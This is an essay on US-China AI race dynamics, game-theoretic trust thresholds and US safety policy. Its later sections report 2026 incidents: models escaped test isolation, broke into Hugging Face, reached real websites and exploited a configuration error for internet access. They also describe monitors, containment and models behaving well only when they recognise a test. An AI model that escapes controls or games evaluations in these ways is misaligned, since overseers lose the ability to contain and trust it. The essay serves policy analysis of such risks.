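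People also disagree widely about the size of America's lead. Astral Codex Ten equates the American advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Babic, a University of Hong Kong professor quoted in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, dismissed Amodei's September proposals as an attempt to hold on to a "vanishing market lead". Trump says America is leading by a lot, which under Amodei's rule would be a reason to allow a longer slowdown.

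If China turns out to be sincere, racing as a precaution was unnecessary, and it meant giving up whatever joint restraint the two governments could have agreed on. That loss could be small if America keeps its lead and goes on negotiating. It is much larger if officials treat every month of caution as a month given to China. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that America can use the time for safety. He argues that a lead of a year or two would leave time to solve safety problems at the critical stage, while a lead of a month or two would not. He would also offer China a share in peaceful benefits once it was clear that America would win. Chip controls fit the same reasoning. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that he saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry"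 during the critical period.

### Why teams that fear disaster may still cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled how a race affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Taking more care slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

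A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind which team wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams can see each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the follower can overtake a leader with safety level *s* only by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking gives the follower a payoff of almost *s* − *Δ*, and letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The leader can choose a safety level of up to *Δ*/*e* without being overtaken, or full safety if *Δ*/*e* exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent with enmity of 0.5, and to zero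 with enmity of 0.3 or less.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Raising *μ* makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners, which lowers the danger.

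Information has a less obvious effect. A team that knows only its own capability chooses safety of *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1). For two teams with *μ* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning, and a stronger team that expects this takes more risks too. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about themselves and each other. The right-hand column shows an exception. When enmity is moderate, teams that know both their own position and their rival's are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that knows the size of its lead can give up some of it to be more careful.

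Every team in this model understands the danger and assigns disaster a value of zero. They cut corners anyway, so a dangerous race between the United States and China would not prove that either government was indifferent. If the follower instead ignores disaster altogether, it chooses no safety, and the leader can win only by keeping its own safety at or below its lead, *Δ*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, this raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the chance stays at 70 per cent. Chinese indifference therefore matters a great deal if Washington and Beijing could tolerate each other's success, but hardly at all if each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as disaster. Bessent's claim that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins comes close to an enmity of 1.

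The model is too simple to yield forecasts. It has one race with one winner, and the teams cannot negotiate, steal from each other or improve safety without losing speed. It still gives some support to both sides of the American argument. A large lead allows caution, as Aschenbrenner says, but only if the leader chooses to be cautious. Lowering enmity between the teams allows more caution with the same lead.

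Accidents also give the United States a selfish reason for restraint. A system that escaped its American developers would endanger Americans regardless of Xi's intentions. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who accepts that estimate can still favour racing if falling behind seems worse, but Chinese bad faith does not remove the risk of an American accident.

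### Would China let America win?

Another argument against racing, like Katzke and Futerman's warning of a pre-emptive attack, relies on Chinese self-interest. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres and power plants. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, racing may fail even for a country that is ahead.

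Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader. The first is that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is that China would then carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He puts the probability of the first at about 70 per cent, and of each of the others at about 60 per cent if the earlier claims hold, which gives about 25 per cent for all three. That result would fall to 15 per cent if each estimate were ten points lower and rise to 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

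China may not expect to lose everything. Delaney notes that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, because command systems can be cut off from outside networks and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to retaliate. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see the danger too late. But AI-driven research could widen a small lead very quickly, and Chinese intelligence agencies would probably be watching.

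Even a frightened China might not attack. Missile strikes on American soil could start a nuclear war, and Chinese leaders might prefer to follow closely behind or steal the models. American companies could also add compute gradually without crossing a clear line, leaving China no obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. A Russian pilot, for example, does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot him down, but he has reason to be careful.

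American leaders might treat Chinese warnings as bluffs, or move AI development into hardened underground sites. But compute is now so concentrated that it would be easy to damage, and most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China.

None of these steps requires Chinese leaders to care about catastrophic AI risk. Fear of American dominance would give China reason enough for sabotage even if its concern about AI risk were only instrumental. Sincere concern would add another motive, because an American system that escaped control could ruin China too. Sincerity matters more for how the crisis ends. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones. He thinks this would make it easier for Washington to back down, but that America would probably escalate if China sabotaged American laboratories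 while racing ahead with its own.

Deterrence of this kind might also lead to war, which is a reason not to count on it. Delaney writes that someone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race should build data centres far from towns and stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that China could interfere without missiles. Someone who prefers the race should instead harden the data centres. Both could support research on alignment and on verifying agreements.

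### The September calls for a slowdown

For years American companies cited competition with China as a reason to move fast, but in 2026 the leaders of several of them asked Washington to find a way to slow down. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter on the subject, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing progress (Fortune, 2026).

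Amodei followed on 12 September with a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, a step Anthropic committed to alone. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent it could be verified. He called for a "speed limit" agreed between the United States and China, and said the two should at least promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Altman, who like Musk backed a slower pace, also urged coordination with China. He told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

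Trump rejected the idea on 13 September, saying that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", though he allowed that some guardrails were possible. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Vice President JD Vance acknowledged the risks but said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted decisive action to slow development. Gold and Wu (2026) reported on 14 September, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that Congress was not close to agreement.

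Trump assumed that the winner takes everything and denied that the danger is real. Vance's answer was about the companies' motives. Neither answer depended on believing that Xi would refuse to slow down, so proof that China was sincere would not have rebutted either one. The public may be easier to persuade. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

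Beijing answered with its complaint about "fear-mongering", and many people in China saw the proposals as an American attempt to stay ahead. Triolo thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on frontier model safety. But he said the two countries had not yet agreed on basics such as the role of government or which models to test, so even with goodwill on both sides, they had little ready to sign.

The administration then pursued smaller measures. In September Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Bessent had proposed the channel and kept chip controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House for an accord on AI. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as press ahead, project optimism and "police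 yourselves". In early October Bessent criticised "alarmism" but granted that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue with China included no commitment to slow AI development.

Amodei has kept to his middle position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wanted American law to limit the pace of self-improving AI and Washington to seek coordination with China without loosening export controls.

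## What happens if Washington misreads Beijing's intentions?

Washington could mistake a Chinese government that wants security for an aggressor and frighten it into racing, or make the opposite mistake and encourage an aggressor to push further. The political scientist Robert Jervis described both errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), when Americans were having much the same argument about the Soviet Union.

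In Robert Jervis's spiral model, neither state wants to attack, but one arms because it can't be sure of the other. Its leaders know they mean no harm and assume their rival knows it too, but the rival sees only the weapons and builds its own. The first state's leaders see no reason for the rival to be alarmed, so they take its build-up as proof of hostile plans and arm further. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand. It makes a small demand, the other states give way to keep the peace, and it concludes that they will give way again. War comes when it demands something they will fight for. The usual examples are the arms build-up before 1914 for the spiral and the appeasement of Hitler for failed deterrence.

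According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, both models describe a government that expects its policy to make the other side comply but gets a war because it has misjudged that side. Threats can restrain an expansionist government but make a frightened one arm faster. Concessions can calm a frightened government but tempt an expansionist one.

### The same facts under each model

Much of what China did in 2026 fits either model. For example, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the AI cooperation organisation China launched in July had 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Launching it could be a defensive step or a bid for influence.

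| Event in 2026 | If China is mainly afraid | If China is mainly ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Xi says AI must stay under human control | He fears the technology and would hold back if America did | He wants America to hold back |
| The Foreign Ministry complains of "fear-mongering" | It resents a plan that would also keep Chinese companies short of chips | It rejects limits on Chinese companies |
| China launches a 29-country AI organisation | It fears losing access to technology and wants partners | It wants to write the rules and weaken American influence |

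The models differ more over what would happen next. Under the spiral model, more American pressure would make China race faster, and a credible offer of restraint would slow it down. Under the deterrence model, pressure would make China more careful, and it would accept American restraint without offering any in return. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is closer to the deterrence model. But China's response might not settle which model is right. If China sped up after new American pressure, one adviser could say that the pressure had caused it and another that the pressure had been too weak.

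An official who ignores how American AI development affects China's behaviour can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Suppose she is 40 per cent confident that China sincerely wants to reduce risk, and thinks a sincere leadership would race with probability 0.3 and an instrumental one with probability 0.9. When Chinese laboratories speed up, her confidence falls to 18 per cent. But the 0.3 estimate may hold only if the United States is not racing. If a sincere leadership facing an American race would join it with probability 0.85, her confidence should fall only to 39 per cent.

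In the original table of policy scores, racing against a sincere China and signing an unverified deep agreement with an instrumental one each have a regret of 50. The two errors differ in how easily Washington could discover them. If China breaks an agreement, American intelligence may eventually find the secret project, though perhaps too late. If Washington races needlessly, China's fearful response looks like the hostility Washington expected, so Washington may never discover its error. American officials learned only afterwards how much a NATO exercise in 1983 had alarmed some people in Moscow.

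### Can AI for defence look different from AI for attack?

A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Jervis asked when states that want only security are likely to end up in conflict. His answer, as summarised in Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), is that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

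The worst case is when attack has the advantage and preparations for attack and defence look alike, because each state gains by moving first and cannot tell what its neighbour is planning. If defence has the advantage but the preparations look alike, states still alarm each other but can wait before acting. If attack has the advantage but the preparations look different, an aggressor's preparations give some warning. The safest case is when defence has the advantage and the preparations look different, since a peaceful state can then protect itself without alarming others.

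With AI, defence and attack often look alike. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help an intruder break in. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Roytburg reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the attempt. The team used an open model from China instead. If a model's safeguards can block a defender as if it were an attacker, a foreign intelligence agency looking at a data centre from outside will find it even harder to tell the two apart.

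Governments also cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could each enter a crisis believing it would win.

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to recognise than other AI work because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because the rest of the economy would not depend on it before it succeeded. However, the size of a data centre shows what a country could train there, not what it intends to do with the result, and the same building could serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman also accept that such projects would be harder to spot if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less compute.

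Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack. It might help someone design a pathogen faster than others could develop a vaccine, or help a navy find enemy submarines. It might also make an impenetrable missile shield possible. The country that built the shield would call it defensive, but its rival would lose the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. James Fearon, a contributor to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. But leaders who wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack first in a crisis.

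Even without a new weapon, the fear that a small lead in AI research could soon become decisive creates the same pressure to act early. A country that waits to learn what its rival intends may lose its chance to respond.

A stronger defence can make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage and lowest somewhere between that point and the largest advantage for attack. If AI now strongly favours attack, modest improvements in defence could therefore reduce welfare before larger ones raised it.

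### How much trust does restraint need?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd turned the spiral model into a game. Each state is either a security seeker, which prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, or an expansionist, which prefers to exploit. Neither knows the other's type. Two security seekers are in an assurance game, in which each wants to cooperate if the other will and to compete if the other won't.

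Suppose that the United States and a sincere China each value mutual restraint at 10, racing while the other holds back at 6, mutual racing at 0, and holding back while the other races at −20. If *q* is the probability Washington gives to Chinese restraint, its expected payoffs are:

- Restraint: 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 30*q* − 20
- Racing: 6*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 6*q*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 24*q* is at least 20, or *q* is at least 0.83. If safeguards, such as early detection of cheating and the ability to restart work quickly, cut the loss from −20 to −4, restraint is worth 14*q* − 4 and *q* needs to be only 0.5. Reducing the temptation to exploit China's restraint helps less. If America gained nothing by racing while China held back, but the possible loss stayed at −20, *q* would still need to be 0.67.

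This probability concerns what China will do, so it depends on more than its leaders' sincerity. If Washington is 90 per cent sure that they are sincere, and 90 per cent sure that sincere leaders could control their laboratories, it can be only 81 per cent confident that China will show restraint, which is slightly too low to justify American restraint. The official who is 40 per cent confident of sincerity would race even with the safeguards. Even with no doubts about enforcement, she would choose restraint only if the loss shrank to about −2.7.

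Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a game with the same structure and show that both sides need enough trust to avoid a race. Suppose Beijing is certain that America is sincere, but Washington thinks the probability of Chinese restraint is only 0.7. Washington races, and Beijing, expecting this, races too. Two sincere governments with plenty of trust can also end up racing, because each does best by racing if it expects the other to race.

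The result changes if Washington holds back first and China sees this before choosing. A sincere China would then hold back too, since that would earn it 10 rather than the 6 it would get from racing. If Washington raced, China would race as well, so Washington could no longer get 6 by racing while China held back. But China might mistake American restraint for racing and race in response.

| How the two sides choose | Trust needed if the loss is −20 | Trust needed if the loss is −4 |
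|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| America first, and China never misreads restraint | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| America first, and China misreads restraint 10% of the time | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| America first, and China misreads restraint 20% of the time | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The table assumes that China reacts to what it thinks the official is doing. If the safeguards are in place and she has no doubts about enforcement, an official who is 40 per cent confident would now hold back first, even if China misread her one time in five. She would race in every case without the safeguards.

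In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated version of the game, two sincere governments eventually learn to cooperate if both find out whenever one has misread the other. If only the side that made the mistake sees the misleading signal, one misreading can lead to permanent conflict. China might race in response to something America never did, and Washington would take that as bad faith. An AI incident channel like the one Bessent proposed in September could help if officials used it to explain how they had interpreted each other's actions.

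Kydd thought that spirals between two security seekers probably accounted for only a small share of conflicts, especially as information improved. He blamed the Cold War mainly on justified American suspicion that the Soviet Union might expand. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute the general claim that such spirals are rare, since in their repeated game, conflict between security seekers can remain fairly likely even when misreadings are extremely rare.

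### Is it really an assurance game?

The threshold of 0.83 comes from invented payoffs, and other payoffs give very different answers. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, exploiting the other side 2, mutual racing 1 and being exploited 0. With these payoffs, a state would hold back if it thought there was even an 11 per cent chance that its rival would do the same. They consider a mutual race so dangerous that being exploited is not much worse. Someone who thinks, like Aschenbrenner, that a lead of a few months could be decisive would give being exploited a much lower score. The gap between 11 and 83 per cent therefore largely reflects disagreement about how bad it is to fall behind, which better knowledge of Xi's intentions would not resolve.

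*Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) instead describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing while the other holds back. If exploiting China's restraint were worth 12 to Washington rather than 6, no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice in a single round. Restraint would require penalties for racing, or repeated dealings in which cheating now would lose Washington China's cooperation later.

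In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched countries are in an assurance game only when the harm from losing control falls between the two thresholds given earlier. When one country is ahead, there is also a case where the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. American reassurance would do little in that case, because the follower isn't racing out of fear.

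*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between the two countries as something closer to the assurance game. Both are better off if both show restraint, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium. An agreement lasts only while each country has enough time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That response time limits the loss from such an advance, much like the safeguards that cut the loss from −20 to −4.

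### When reassurance is rational

Glaser argues that a state should care whether its rival feels safe out of self-interest, because a frightened rival is more dangerous. Reassurance is rational if the rival is probably motivated by fear and the state can show restraint without seriously weakening its own defences. This is easier when defence has the advantage over offence and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Competition makes more sense if the rival is probably greedy, meaning it wants gains it doesn't need for its security, and if restraint would leave the state exposed.

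A government may be both greedy and afraid. In a 1992 article on the spiral and deterrence models, Glaser argued that a state facing such a rival should be strong enough to stop an attack without threatening one. That advice suits the mixed cases described earlier, such as a China that fears AI accidents but also wants to overtake America. It is hard to follow in AI because the same model can often be used for both attack and defense.

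Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, sees fewer opportunities for safe reassurance. If defence has a clear advantage, every state has a reason to adopt defensive capabilities, so adopting them reveals little about a state's motives, and the state would need to make large concessions to prove them. He concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when defence and attack can be told apart and neither has the advantage. By that standard, Washington and Beijing could seldom reassure each other about AI without accepting some danger. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that reassurance can still work if trustworthy states are willing to run larger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

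### Beijing also has to judge Washington

A sincere Chinese leadership would likewise have to decide whether American calls for safety were meant to reduce a shared danger or to preserve a lead. It has some reasons for suspicion. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Amodei wrote the same year of using AI for military superiority and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American chip controls, which could help cause a spiral, give Chinese officials another reason to think that Washington wants to hold their country down.

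Chinese experts who write for foreign readers express doubt about partnership but don't rule out cooperation. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that the two countries may find it hard to become partners in AI but share a responsibility not to create systemic or even existential risk together. A Chinese commentary published by China-US Focus warns of an intensifying spiral in AI weapons, and says fake video and other manipulation could do more damage when each country is already watching the other's intentions closely. These writers may not reflect what Xi Jinping thinks, but they show that some Chinese experts also worry about a spiral.

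In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that America's behaviour today might be weak evidence of how it would act once AI had made it far more powerful, when penalties that seem large now might seem trivial. The second, the type shift problem, is that America's aims could change when new leaders took office or existing ones discovered what they could get away with.

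The power shift could lead two governments to compete even if they understood each other perfectly. A second MIT OpenCourseWare handout reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception and describes those that arise from security competition as tragic spirals. Even if Beijing correctly concluded that today's American leaders want only security, it might still fear what they would do with superintelligence. Washington has the same reason to doubt promises China makes while behind.

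A public promise might not solve this. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a rival if the country gained by it. A promise from the government might also leave Beijing worried about American companies. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Still, they think partial reassurance could be useful. Beijing may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use one to destroy its rivals. A modest promise might then be enough to make a preventive attack seem unnecessary.

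### Trump and Xi on guardrails

Trump and Xi have sent each other quite different public signals about AI. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control.

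China's account of the private talks between Trump and Xi made Trump sound more cooperative. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese account quoted him as saying that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own account by the following morning. Euronews reported that in Shenzhen in November, Trump again warned against regulation and Xi again called for human control, though Trump also spoke in favour of minimal guardrails.

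Beijing could reasonably infer from Trump's statements that he was unlikely to impose strict limits on American frontier developers soon. The statements should also make Beijing less suspicious that he was using safety talk to trick China into slowing down, because a president trying to do that would not normally reject limits in public. But in the assurance game, a sincere China is more likely to race when it becomes less confident of American restraint. Bessent's proposal for an incident channel, made the same week, was a reason not to assume that Washington would refuse narrower measures.

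Washington could learn even less from Xi's call for human control than it would have if Trump had been asking for limits, because Xi had little reason to fear that Trump would respond by proposing strict rules for both countries. Roytburg also notes that Xi's phrase closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, and that it let China present itself as the responsible power. A sincere leader could have made the same remarks, but an American offer of specific mutual limits would have been a better test of Xi's sincerity.

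Trump's claim that China shared his position may not have been entirely wrong, since Xi had not asked for a pause or inspections either.

### Where the arms-race comparison may mislead

Some critics doubt that both countries are racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and notes that the secrecy of the nuclear arms race is missing. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who believes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. China could be hiding a project, so the public evidence is not conclusive. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American warnings that China is racing could lead China to start.

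The spiral model also treats each country as a single actor that arms for its own safety. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that AI differs from earlier strategic technologies because it has many civilian uses and depends on private companies. Those companies would still compete for customers even if Trump and Xi fully trusted each other, so the two countries could keep racing by accident unless their governments restrained their developers.

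National prestige is another motive that reassurance would not remove. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Barnhart's work on the American-Soviet space race, which was partly a contest for status, and its possible parallels with AI. If China's leaders want the world's best models mainly for status, an American promise not to attack would give them little reason to slow down. But they might accept strict safety rules that let them keep competing for first place.

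## Which American safety measures pay off whatever China intends?

A no-regret measure is worth adopting for the United States whether China is a sincere risk-reducer or an instrumental rival. To identify one, an official applies the dominance rule to one measure at a time, comparing American policy with and without it to see whether adding it helps under both hypotheses.

The cost of a safety measure may depend on what China does, even if the benefit doesn't. Suppose a month of extra testing would cut the chance of a $500 billion AI accident from 3 to 2 per cent, a benefit of $5 billion. The delay would cost $1 billion if China held back too and $4 billion if China used the month to catch up, so the extra month is worthwhile either way. Three months might cut the chance to 1.5 per cent, a benefit of $7.5 billion, but would cost $3 billion or $12 billion, so they would be worthwhile only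 if China held back. These numbers are invented, but with many real measures, too, only a modest version is worthwhile whatever China does.

### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

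Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic described four cases in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

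These incidents fell far short of catastrophe, and models with their normal safeguards might not have attacked Hugging Face. But the incidents show that some of the danger has nothing to do with China, since American companies built the models, ran the tests and misconfigured the networks. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a rule that applied only to models on sale would have applied too late to prevent it.

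### Containing models in training

Containment means running a model where it can do little harm if it misbehaves. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August.

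OpenAI also built a new monitoring system. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

In September the monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes reported that by November the company was training models without live internet access and having teams of its own models try to break out. It could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI did not claim its barriers were impossible to breach.

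In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company announced the change in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. That same month, it gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees.

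Better isolation and monitoring pass the no-regret test fairly easily. They reduce the chance of an American accident under either hypothesis, and if China is an instrumental rival, some of the same barriers also keep its spies out. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than updating its weights). A long hold on the largest training run is harder to justify, because an instrumental rival would use the time. It passes the test only if the run would be dangerous enough without better safeguards.

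For now, the companies choose how strict to be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wants this documentation to become a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, but concedes that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

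### Testing and incident reporting

In a pre-release test, evaluators try to get a model to help design a pathogen, attack a power grid or deceive its operators. If they succeed, the developer can add safeguards or hold the model back. Americans gain from this whatever China does, because terrorists and criminals could use the same model. The results also give the two governments something concrete to compare if China is sincere, and give Washington an idea of what similar Chinese models could do if it isn't.

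Testing costs little money but can take a long time. It is also imperfect, since a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. The July break-in began as a test, so evaluators need good containment before they test for dangerous abilities.

Incident reporting helps AI companies avoid each other's failures. If OpenAI tells a regulator how a model got through a network barrier, the regulator can ask Anthropic and Google to check for the same weakness. Most of the benefit comes from American companies learning from each other, which doesn't require alerting China. Reporting takes staff time and can embarrass the company, and a detailed report might teach attackers something. Companies can limit that risk by reporting to the government in confidence and publishing after they have fixed the flaw.

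California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The usefulness of incident reporting depends heavily on how a law defines an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The state definitions require actual harm in some categories but include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls. The federal draft requires no actual harm but omits the deception category. A useful definition would cover both near misses and deception, so that regulators learn a model has escaped its developer's controls before anyone is hurt.

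### What the federal bills would require

Three federal bills would make parts of this compulsory. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. They differ in who does the testing and how much discretion companies keep:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The sponsors' outline also includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
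- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It relies on independent organisations for testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that varied by the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

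The SAFE draft comes closest to dealing with the July break-in, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. They describe no provision in any of the three bills for DNA screening, repairing critical software or funding alignment research.

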